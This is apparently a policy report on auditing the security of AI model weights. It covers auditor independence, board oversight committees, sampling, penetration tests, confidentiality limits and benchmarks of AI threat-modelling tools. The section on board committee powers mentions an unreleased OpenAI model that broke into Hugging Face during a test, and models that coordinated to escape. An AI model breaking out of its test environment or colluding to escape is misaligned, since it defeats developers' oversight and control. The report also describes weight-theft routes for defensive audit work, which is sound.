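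Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If a sample of 1,000 access grants contained three without a second approval, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another a material deviation. The developer could prevent this disagreement by defining in its framework what counts as a pass, but it may prefer not to, because vague frameworks are legally safer.

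### How other fields supervise auditors

Accountants faced a similar problem after the fraud at Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can fine or bar firms and individuals. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

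Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from managers. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Illinois could copy this rule without creating a new agency.

Security certification usually relies on accreditation. A certification body audits a company against a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. An accreditation body supervises the certification body by reviewing its procedures and watching its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. This costs a state little because accreditation bodies already exist. But an unaccredited firm can often still sell certificates, and customers have to know enough to reject those certificates.

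A comparable system exists for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

This settles who oversees the auditor, but only for one kind of audit. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but not that it could withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate, let alone a foreign state. For audits of the security of model weights, a regulator could require auditors to be accredited for information security audits and also test their experience with AI infrastructure.

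Some audit firms want the accord to have rules of this kind. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an assessment starts, and independent reviews of the assessment's quality.

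The commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), linked to Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a related case. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would profit from rules that favour established auditors, but the National Law Review article identifies the same omissions. However, strict accreditation could exclude research groups such as METR and Apollo, which know far more about frontier models than most audit firms do. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. A regulator could accredit the firm that leads the audit and let it bring in specialists, as long as the firm took responsibility for their independence and work.

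### When the certificate itself is in doubt

A dispute over the start-up Delve shows what can happen when customers can't judge the work behind a certificate. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had supplied customers with fabricated evidence and that audit firms had approved ready-made conclusions with little checking. Delve called the account misleading and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final reports.

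By Delve's own description, given in its defence, one company's software organises the evidence and another company signs the conclusion. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how much the second company checked. The accusation against Delve was anonymous and does not establish that any particular report was false. The independent tests of the payment card industry's scanning tools are firmer evidence. Accreditors and regulators should test audits in the same way, by repeating part of the work on a few each year.

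### Who should choose and pay

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence on this question. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

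The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the security of a company's weights. But the result supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than its own arrangement, and it suggests that a rule against payment by results is not enough.

A regulator could collect a levy from developers, as New York will for its new supervisory office, and use it to assign and pay auditors. Random assignment would achieve little at first because there are only two or three qualified firms. Until the market grows, it would be better to let the board committee choose from a list of accredited auditors, but to require the regulator's approval for any early dismissal. The company would still pay the auditor, but it would be harder to remove one who reported problems.

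### What the board committee needs

The accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems, but it does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious one. It also does not expressly give the committee power to stop anything. A company should write the required response and this power into the committee's charter.

For weight security, the committee should receive:

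- the full reports of the internal team and external auditor, at the same time as managers and before anyone shortens them;
- a list of unapproved grants of access, emergency exceptions and overdue repairs;
- an account of each security incident, including how the company learned of it;
- every request for documents, systems or interviews that managers refused;
- any proposal to weaken the company's published framework, before it takes effect.

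How a company learns of an incident can matter as much as the incident itself. For example, the outside tip about Anthropic's contractors should have prompted a committee to ask about the company's own monitoring.

The committee should also meet regularly with the external auditor and the head of the internal team, without managers in the room. Both may admit doubts in private that they would leave out of a report their client or employer will read.

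A committee needs more than the power to block a model's release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during a test was unreleased, so a veto over releases would not have stopped that test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to exercise more control, lists the decisions that employees made during that episode: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when models coordinated to escape, and how quickly to resume training and evaluation.

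Theft creates the same problem, because weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them. The committee should therefore be able to halt the training, testing or internal use of any model the company can't protect. It should also be able to block transfers of weights to a new supplier or data centre, and any change that lowers the protection promised in the framework.

Managers should keep control of routine decisions. If directors had to approve every software update, they would soon delay urgent repairs or approve updates without reading them. Most board committees meet only a few times a year, so the charter should also let the chair order a temporary halt within hours and convene the committee afterwards.

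### How existing bodies are composed

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows how a company can separate such a body from its managers. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman. Its four members were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, who chaired it; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

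That was a sensible mix for security, since Nakasone knew how intelligence agencies work and Kolter understood the models. When OpenAI later reorganised its business under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee kept the authority to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Not For Private Gain describes safety and security as the narrow area in which full non-profit control survived. The Hugging Face attack still happened under this arrangement, which suggests that a committee with strong formal powers can achieve little if nobody brings it the decision in time.

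Unlike a board committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and could only replace directors, who might then act. The trust is therefore a useful protection against a board that repeatedly ignores security, but it is far too slow for deciding whether to shut down a compromised server.

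According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The company announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined them. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The company needs a committee of the board itself to satisfy the accord's fourth layer. The directors elected by the trust would be the natural members, because neither the founders nor outside investors could vote them out.

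### Directors who depend on management

One objection to board oversight is that directors work part-time and know only what managers tell them. Few could read an access log or judge whether a chip isolates its memory properly. Managers prepare the papers, choose the order of the agenda and can describe a serious weakness in reassuring technical language. A committee might therefore appear to supervise security while adding little actual oversight.

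The board can avoid some of this dependence. At least one committee member should have run security for an organisation that faced capable attackers. The committee should have its own budget to hire experts, as the audit committees of listed companies already do under Sarbanes-Oxley. It can also ask the external auditor to examine a particular subject. Even directors who don't understand every control can ask why 12 people used the emergency exception last month, or why a repair is three months late.

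Better directors would not help with a problem nobody in the company has noticed, such as the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The committee depends on the quality of the checks below it, and its most important decisions may be whom to appoint as auditor and how much to let them examine.

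## Carrying out a security audit

The Cloud Security Alliance, which writes much of the cloud security industry's guidance, has published a procedure for auditing companies that train AI models, called *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). AICM stands for AI Controls Matrix, the alliance's catalogue of controls in 18 domains, from access management to the security of staff laptops.

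For some controls, the auditor interviews the people who run the control, obtains a complete list of everything it applies to, inspects the evidence for a sample of those items, and evaluates the result. For many others, the guidelines give only a short list of things to verify. When auditing access to model weights, the auditor should also try the control in person and, with the company's permission, attack it.

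### Fixing the scope and criteria

The audit contract should state what the auditor will examine, for which period and against which criteria. For the two-approval rule, the contract could cover every grant of read access to the weights of the covered models in one calendar year and count even one unapproved grant as a finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass criteria before they see any results. If an auditor finds three failures before deciding how many are acceptable, the company may persuade the auditor to accept three.

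The auditor also needs the right to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. Otherwise a company could technically keep its promises while its most serious risks stayed outside the audit. If the auditor and the company agree to leave something out, such as a supplier's data centre, they should record the exclusion and the reason in the contract.

The alliance's guidelines can't supply all the criteria. An auditor following them checks that somebody approves access to models and that logs record it, but a single approval would meet the guidelines. Any requirement for a second approval has to come from the company's own framework or a regulator's rule.

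Some of the guidelines are also mistaken. For example, one control restricts AI agents to the tools they need, but the audit steps listed under it concern users' consent to training and the removal of their records. An auditor could complete every step without checking whether an agent can reach the weights. Auditors will need to use their professional judgement here, as the alliance expects them to.

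Vague commitments are harder to audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own published framework. The reviewer can use the framework as written, or first translate it into specific controls and check each one. Translation takes longer but makes the result less dependent on the reviewer's opinion. If a commitment is too vague to translate, the reviewer can report that compliance was impossible to determine. This is much better than a pass, because the company then knows which commitment to rewrite.

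Homewood and colleagues also suggest that companies save time by reviewing themselves first and fixing what they find. The auditor should ask for the results of that internal review. Without them, the auditor could easily miss a fault that lasted ten months and ended a week before the audit.

### Listing every model and every copy

An auditor needs a complete list of a company's models to draw a fair sample. Under the alliance's guidelines, the auditor first builds this list from the company's model registry (its catalogue of models) and the systems that researchers use to track experiments. The auditor then compares the list with the logs of training jobs, the repositories that hold the models' designs, and the deployment pipelines, which automatically move finished models onto the servers where people use them.

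Suppose the registry lists 40 models, but the logs show 43 training jobs that each saved a model. The auditor asks about the three unlisted models. One may have come from a failed run and been deleted, which the auditor can confirm from the storage records. Another may be a researcher's experiment that is still on a disk. The third may be a modified version of a registered model that a pipeline sent to a supplier. The last two belong in the registry, and the company needs to explain why they were missing.

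Auditors should also check that every registered model has a matching training job. A model without one may have come from another company, or the training logs may have a gap. A gap would weaken every later conclusion that relied on those logs.

This kind of comparison can expose failures in other controls. For example, checking the list of filtered services against the deployment pipelines might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

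A model can exist in many copies. Besides the main stored copy and its backups, developers keep versions saved during training, temporary copies that help servers load a model quickly, and compressed copies that run on less hardware. The alliance has a separate control for temporary storage, and its audit steps cover the systems that distribute weights between servers.

The guidelines also have auditors check that the company computes a digital fingerprint of each saved model to detect tampering. An auditor could use the same fingerprints to search the company's storage for stray copies. Compression changes the fingerprint, so the auditor would also need to look for unusually large files and trace the jobs that compress models.

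Along with the list of models, the audit needs a list of everyone and everything that might have access to them. Under the guidelines, this identity inventory distinguishes people, software accounts and AI agents. The auditor also checks whether automated pipelines create temporary credentials that nobody manages. If they do, software may be able to read the weights without the access grant that two people would otherwise have to approve.

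Almost all these records come from the company. If a team trained a model on separate machines and registered nothing, the model could be missing from all of them. Bills from cloud providers and chip suppliers are harder for the company to alter and might reveal unexplained computing power. Brundage and colleagues call the systematic version of this check compute accounting, but consider it technically difficult and mainly suited to the higher assurance levels. An auditor who doesn't attempt it should say that the audit could not rule out undisclosed models.

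### Interviews and records

The auditor should choose whom to interview, and should include the engineers who use the control as well as the managers who designed it. The auditor could ask an engineer, "How would you get access to the weights this afternoon?" and ask an approver how they decide on requests and when they last refused one. If the approver describes careful checks but the log shows that they accepted hundreds of requests within seconds of receiving them, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate.

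People may hold back in these interviews. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect pay that depends on the company's success. A confidentiality agreement may also make them unsure what they can legally tell an outsider. The company can reduce the problem by explaining in writing what the agreement allows, and by letting the auditor hold private interviews and receive anonymous reports.

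What people say then has to match the records. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, which for the two-approval rule would include:

- the written policy (structural);
- the description of how a request moves from one approver to the next (procedural);
- interviews with staff about what happens in practice (operational);
- the access log and the settings of the live system (technical).

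The least demanding review they suggest uses only structural information. For access to model weights, such a review would show little more than that the company has a policy.

The alliance's steps on access give the auditor records for checking whether privileged access expires, whether former staff lose it promptly, and whether someone independent reviews the approvals. The auditor samples approved exceptions to check whether each had a reason, an approver and an end date. The auditor also takes recent departures from normal practice and looks for the matching exceptions, which can reveal emergency access that nobody recorded as an emergency.

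### What a sample of 60 can find

Suppose a developer made 10,000 grants of access to its weights in a year, and the auditor examines a random sample of 60. If 5 per cent of all grants broke the two-approval rule, each grant in the sample has a 95 per cent chance of being valid. The chance that all 60 are valid is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 per cent.

The auditor would therefore find at least one violation about 95 times in 100. But if only 10 of the 10,000 grants broke the rule, each grant in the sample has a 99.9 per cent chance of being valid, and the chance of finding a violation is much lower:

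1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

These formulas assume the auditor could draw the same grant twice. In practice auditors don't draw a grant twice, but with 10,000 grants this makes almost no difference. The table shows how the required sample grows as violations become rarer.

| Grants that broke the rule, out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
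|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 | 45% | About 295 |
| 10 | 5.8% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

If the auditor finds no violations in 60 grants, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all grants broke the rule. There could still be nearly 500 unapproved grants. That level of assurance may be enough for a rule about staff training, but the pass rule for access to weights allows no failures, so a small sample can't show that the company kept it, though a single violation in the sample would prove that the company broke it.

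Auditors can improve their chances of finding violations by looking where they are most likely to occur. Under the alliance's guidelines on isolating AI tools, for instance, auditors sort components by risk and examine the riskiest more closely. For access grants, an auditor might examine every emergency exception, every grant to a contractor and every grant made in someone's last month at the company. This selection may turn up more problems than a random sample, but the auditor can't use its failure rate to estimate the rate among all 10,000. It is best to examine both kinds of sample and report the results separately.

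### Checking the whole log

A computer can check all 10,000 grants in seconds. For each grant, a short program would test whether:

- two different people approved it before the access began;
- neither approver had requested the access or reported to the person who did;
- both were on the list of authorised approvers that day;
- the access ended within 30 days or received fresh approval.

The program needs staff records as well as the access log, because it has to check who reported to whom when each grant was made. Some of the grants it flags will be false alarms, for example because two systems' clocks are out of sync, so a person has to review each flagged grant. The auditor should either write the program or test the company's version on a copy of the log with a few planted violations.

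Even a perfect result would show only that the recorded grants followed the rule. To look for unrecorded access, the auditor can compare the log with the permissions in the live system and with the servers' records of who read the weights. Any read without a valid grant is a finding. Under the alliance's guidelines, auditors also check that the company receives an alert when logging fails. A simple extra test is to make a harmless grant through an unusual route, such as a backup system, and see whether it appears in the log.

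The same data can reveal approvers who accept everything, such as one who approved 2,000 requests in a year and refused none.

### Repeating the control and attacking it

In reperformance, auditors carry out a control themselves instead of relying on records of it. For the two-approval rule, the auditor would start with a request with only one approval, then try variations: the same person approves twice from two accounts, the requester acts as an approver, or an AI agent supplies the second approval. They would also let a test grant expire and try to use it the next day. The auditor needs to repeat each test on every route to the weights, because the main store may enforce the rule while the training cluster does not.

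All 10,000 access requests could be valid even in a year when someone stole the model, because a thief who took over an engineer's open session or copied a backup would never make a request. Finding these rarer routes requires testers who try to break in.

Under the alliance's guidelines, the auditor confirms that the company tests its models against specialised attacks, and reads the test reports. The guidelines list three kinds of attack: model inversion, which recovers training data from a model's answers; extraction, which reconstructs a model by querying it many times; and evasion, which uses inputs crafted so that the model handles them wrongly. A company could withstand all three and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server, so an audit of weight security also needs to include a test attack on the infrastructure.

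The company must authorise this attack in writing, because the same actions without permission could be a crime. The authorisation lists the systems and dates, any forbidden methods, and a person to call if something breaks. If a cloud provider or another company owns some of the machines, it may also have to agree. The testers choose their routes partly from the company's threat model, a structured account of who might attack and how. They should check the threat model with particular care if an AI system wrote it.

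To test protection against insiders, the company can give the testers an ordinary engineer's account and see whether they can reach a decoy file. Few people should know about the test in advance, so that the security team responds as it normally would. The auditor records how far the testers got, which alarms went off and how long the team took to react. If the testers copy the decoy and nobody notices for two days, the company has problems with both its barriers and its monitoring.

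### Grading findings and retesting repairs

Every violation of a strict rule is a finding, but some are far more urgent than others. Suppose an engineer had unapproved access to model weights for two hours and never opened the files, while a contractor had it for three weeks and downloaded part of the strongest model. Only the contractor's access requires an immediate search for stolen weights. To grade a finding, the auditor should consider which model was exposed, for how long, what the person did with the access, and whether another control would have stopped a theft.

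The auditor should also look for the cause. If three unapproved grants all came from one software error, the error could produce hundreds more, so it may deserve a higher grade than three separate slips.

Before finalising the findings, the auditor shows them to the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set opportunities to correct factual errors and add context, and keeping their responses in the audit record. For example, the company might find a missing approval in another system. The auditor would then check its date, since an approval given after the access began would not count. The company can supply evidence at this stage but should not be able to negotiate the grade.

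The Cloud Security Alliance's companion document, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), describes what companies should do next. They should rank their findings by risk, give each an owner and a deadline, and escalate serious ones that fall behind schedule. After a repair, they should test again and keep the results from before and after.

The retest has to show that the fault can't easily recur. If a company only obtained the missing signatures for last year's grants, its system would still be faulty. The auditor should first repeat the exact test that failed. Then, after the repaired system has run for a while, they should check every new grant. At 10,000 grants a year, one month would provide about 830. The following year's auditor should confirm that someone independent verified the repair, and should look for the same fault elsewhere.

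### How auditors can see secrets safely

All this requires access to logs, system designs and records of past incidents that the company has good reason to keep confidential. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and keep the material confidential. It may also restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing anything.

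Homewood and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as setting up a review room, escorting visitors, checking equipment in and out, and logging every file the reviewers open. Brundage and colleagues add "clean teams", a practice from company mergers. The people on these teams see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

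These limits are reasonable, but some of them make the evidence weaker. The table gives ways to reduce the damage.

| Limit | How it can weaken the evidence | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reads documents only in a review room | The company may supply a flattering selection | The auditor chooses from a full index and compares some documents with the live systems |
| No notes or copies | The auditor relies on memory, and nobody can recheck the work | The company seals a copy of the evidence, and the auditor keeps its digital fingerprint |
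| An escort attends every meeting | Staff speak less freely | The escort waits outside during interviews |
| The company removes names from logs | The auditor can't tell whether the two approvers were different people | The company replaces each name with the same code throughout, and the auditor checks a few identities |
| Company staff run all searches | They could leave out awkward results | The auditor writes the search, watches it run and checks that it finds a planted record |

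The ban on notes is the most serious limit, because a regulator that later doubts the conclusion will need to see what the auditor saw. The Illinois bill requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but this requirement does not explicitly cover the underlying evidence. Keeping a sealed copy of that evidence would solve this. The fingerprint would let anyone confirm later that the company had not changed the files, without revealing anything about their contents.

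A log of the files an auditor opens helps detect spying, but it also shows the company what the auditor is interested in. Staff could then prepare answers or repair a fault before the auditor asked about it. Brundage and colleagues say that the secure environments in which auditors test models should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. For document reviews, a small security team with no part in the audited work could withhold the log from everyone else until the audit ends.

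If a company refuses access altogether without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't obtain enough evidence. A company with a legitimate concern can avoid an adverse inference by offering a substitute, such as a supervised demonstration in place of a network diagram. The auditor should then state that access was limited and lower the confidence of the conclusion accordingly.

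### The auditor as a route of attack

Even a careful auditor makes the company easier to attack in some ways. The audit file lists where the company's defences failed, so a spy might try to steal it rather than search for those weaknesses. An attacker could also bribe a member of the audit team, infect a laptop the team brings into the building, or use a test account that nobody closed.

Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This shows that outside access is a danger, but the figure covers all third parties and doesn't show how often auditors were responsible. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 also started with legitimate access to other parts of the company's systems.

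Homewood and colleagues rate the ability to handle sensitive information as "high" for security audit firms and the largest accounting firms, "medium" for evaluation groups such as METR, and "low" for specialist AI audit firms. These are judgements about whole categories, so an individual firm may be much better or worse. A developer that needs a specialist from a less secure organisation can have that person work only on the developer's premises and with its equipment.

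The company should treat auditors as it treats employees with similar access. It should vet them, give each person only the material they need, and apply the two-approval rule to any account that could read the weights. Export controls may prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so the lead auditor needs to know about these restrictions before choosing the team. The contract should make the audit firm liable for leaks. When the work ends, someone should close every test account, remove the testers' software and confirm that no confidential files remain on the auditor's machines.

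Homewood and colleagues think the security benefits of a review may outweigh the risks it creates, because reviewers find weaknesses that the company can then fix. That seems right for an audit of access to model weights, as long as the auditor's own access is narrow and temporary. A permanent audit team with broad access would need stronger protection, since an attacker would have years to target its members.

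### Signs of a weak audit

A weak audit often starts with a narrow scope. The report may cover the public product but leave out the training cluster, the backups or a supplier that holds copies of the weights. A reader can compare the list of systems in the report with the company's announcements of new models and data centres. If something important is missing without explanation, the report's conclusion may not apply to the systems a thief would target.

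Evidence that staff created for the auditor's visit is harder to spot from outside. An auditor should be suspicious if the policy dates from the previous week, if the logs begin just before the visit, or if someone entered dozens of approvals within a few minutes. The auditor should trust screenshots less than data exported while they watch, because staff can edit a screenshot or choose when to take it. The auditor can also wait until arrival to say which dates they will examine, and compare current settings with an old backup. One defence contractor switched on multifactor authentication during the Pentagon's audit, so an auditor who arrived a day later might have seen only a working control.

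Some controls are documented but not in place. *Delve*, by the anonymous group DeepDelver, alleges that customers of the start-up Delve published web pages listing security measures they had never implemented. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group also claimed that 493 of the 494 audit reports it examined were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors. Delve disputes the accusations. It says that what critics called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

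Audit reports normally use standard wording, so similarity between them proves little on its own. A genuine report should still contain details that could apply only to one company, such as how many grants of access the auditor examined, which tests they ran and what went wrong. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that readers also be wary when dozens of organisations all report no incidents. A developer whose staff received 10,000 grants of access in a year would probably have at least a few irregularities, and an auditor who found none should explain how they searched for them.

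An audit's conclusions about an AI system can also become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version and configuration. The conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. They would have auditors examine slow-moving subjects such as governance once or twice a year, review major events such as training runs as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

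For access to weights, the conditions should include the storage sites, the approval software and the suppliers that hold copies. If the developer opens a data centre in March, the auditor should check access there before the developer moves weights in. A customer who reads the previous year's report in April should ask whether anyone checked access at the new data centre.

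## Using AI to model threats: how well it works

A company's threat model sets out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. Companies build safeguards against the threats they list, and auditors mostly test those safeguards, so an unlisted threat usually gets no safeguard and no test. This is why Anthropic's biological weapons filters missed its vendors' feedback platforms.

A good threat model takes skilled people many hours, and software companies change their systems constantly, so some have begun using language models for part of the work. Researchers who tested these tools have reported scores ranging from poor to near-perfect, largely because they measured different things.

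### From a diagram to a list of threats

A team modelling threats usually starts by asking what it is building, what could go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the analysis was thorough enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* traces these four questions to the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of the field's principles.

The team answers the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities, such as customers; processes, which act on data; data stores; and the data flows that connect them (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*).

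A simple diagram of a system that serves a model would have two external entities, the customer and the developer's engineer. The customer sends a prompt to a gateway, which checks the customer's key, records the request in a log and passes the prompt to a server. The server loads the model's weights from the weight store, computes an answer and returns it through the gateway. The engineer installs new versions of the model through a deployment pipeline, which writes them to the weight store. The gateway, server and pipeline are processes, and the log and weight store are data stores. The team marks trust boundaries where data passes between parts that different people control, such as the link between the customer and the gateway.

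The team then checks each element against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 and Microsoft popularised. The table shows STRIDE applied to the example.

| Kind of threat | Element | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Customer | A stranger uses a stolen key to query a restricted model | Keys that expire quickly |
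| Tampering | Weight store | An insider replaces the weights with an altered version | The server checks a digital fingerprint before loading |
| Repudiation (denying an action when no record proves it) | Engineer | An engineer copies the weights and deletes the log entry | A log that engineers cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | Server | An intruder copies the weights and sends them out | Limits on outgoing data |
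| Denial of service | Gateway | An attacker floods it with long prompts | A usage limit for each customer |
| Elevation of privilege | Deployment pipeline | An account meant only for installing models gains the right to read all of them | Two approvals for any new permission |

Most elements face several of these threats. For example, an attacker could read the log, alter it, or fill it until it stops recording. So the full list for even this small system could have dozens of entries.

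The team next ranks the threats, often by combining how likely each one is with how much harm it would do. A flood of prompts is likely but temporary, whereas copied weights can't be taken back, so theft would probably rank higher even if it were much rarer. For each threat, the team decides whether to reduce the risk, accept it or transfer it, for example to an insurer. Yun (2026) notes in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* that security engineers may propose a safeguard and a software manager may postpone it because the release schedule is busy. A listed threat can therefore still lack a working safeguard.

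Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed test of completeness, so analysts spend time rereading their material in case they missed something. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which STRIDE took a lot of time and analysts using it still overlooked threats. An AI tool could therefore make mistakes and still improve on what a company does now.

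### How the tools work

Most of these tools combine a general language model with software that feeds it information and checks its answers. Some start from a diagram and a written description, while others read the source code. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues built one of these code-reading tools at Amazon Web Services and describe it in *ThreatForest* (2026). One AI agent reads a system's code and summarises its services, login methods and data flows, and an ordinary program rejects the summary if a required field is empty. Another agent writes each threat as a sentence in a fixed pattern that states who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do and what would result.

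ThreatForest then builds an attack tree for each threat, with the attacker's goal at the top and branches showing ways to reach it. For example, to copy the weights, an attacker might steal a backup or take over an engineer's account, and taking over the account might require both a password and a hardware key. The tool matches each step to a catalogue of known attack techniques and suggests safeguards. Human experts can correct the summary of the system, answer follow-up questions about it and edit the list of threats before the tool continues.

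Many tools also search catalogues of threats before they write anything, a step called retrieval, because a language model's own knowledge may be vague or out of date. Software converts each catalogue entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the entries closest to the description of the system and adds them to the prompt. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this to cars, using 12,786 published software vulnerabilities and 140 accounts of security events. It also stored the connections between components, so that the model could follow an attack from, for instance, a car's entertainment system to its brakes.

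The last stage is filtering. ThreatForest rejects any threat that refers to a component missing from its summary. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tests ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model to find and remove invented threats. Filters like these shorten the list but cannot add threats the model missed.

### Tests against experts and known flaws

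*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with four baselines that represented novice and expert analysts, using two complex applications with biometric authentication as test cases. The tools' threats somewhat resembled those in the baselines, but the tools performed poorly, particularly at finding expert-level threats. The wording of the prompt affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability did.

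The researchers matched the tools' threats to the human ones automatically, with software that compares the meaning of sentences. Poor matching could have made the tools' scores too low or too high. Leo and colleagues used similar software to match attack steps to catalogue entries, and a panel of language models judged only 29 per cent of its matches defensible. When they had a language model produce the whole analysis in one request, the figure was 63 per cent.

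Adamov and colleagues avoided the need for a human baseline by using two applications that their makers had deliberately filled with security flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of both to ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's conventional, rule-based threat modelling tool. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in a tool's output described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

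On AzureGoat, a set of cloud services, ThreMoLIA covered all 7 known flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 4. On VulnBank, a mock banking application with 63 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 and ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only the diagram. Adding one piece of documentation raised ThreMoLIA's score to 54, but adding a second reduced it to 52. Combining the results from those two set-ups gave the best score, 58.

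Part of the gap came from 10 flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all 10, while Microsoft's tool found none. ThreMoLIA still did better on the other 53 flaws, finding 48 at best, against 35 for Microsoft's tool.

These are good results, but the researchers developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and its best score combined several runs while Microsoft's tool ran once on each application. GPT-5 might also have seen the applications during training, though the team renamed them to reduce that risk. The biggest limitation is that the researchers did not count false alarms. They argued that a threat without a matching flaw isn't necessarily wrong, because the number of valid threats to a system has no upper limit. This is true, but a tool might cover every flaw by listing a thousand vague threats, which would be almost useless to the engineer who had to read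 them.

The two studies are compatible, because practice applications tend to contain flaws that security professionals already understand well, while an expert may find threats that depend on an unusual design. The weak performance on expert-level threats is more worrying for an AI developer that fears foreign intelligence services, because those attackers have the resources to look for routes that an ordinary analyst would miss.

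### Why the scores vary so much

A model's score can halve when only the scoring framework changes. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) gave six language models the code for 100 systems designed for Amazon's cloud and compared their answers with threat models by security engineers. It scored the answers against three frameworks: STRIDE, the top-ten list of software risks from the security non-profit OWASP, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The table gives the percentage of the engineers' threats that each model identified when it was also given three worked examples and a description of how the components were connected.

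| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 90.0 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.7 | 74.8 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 85.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.8 | 71.8 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 62.4 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.6 | 15.4 | 8.2 |

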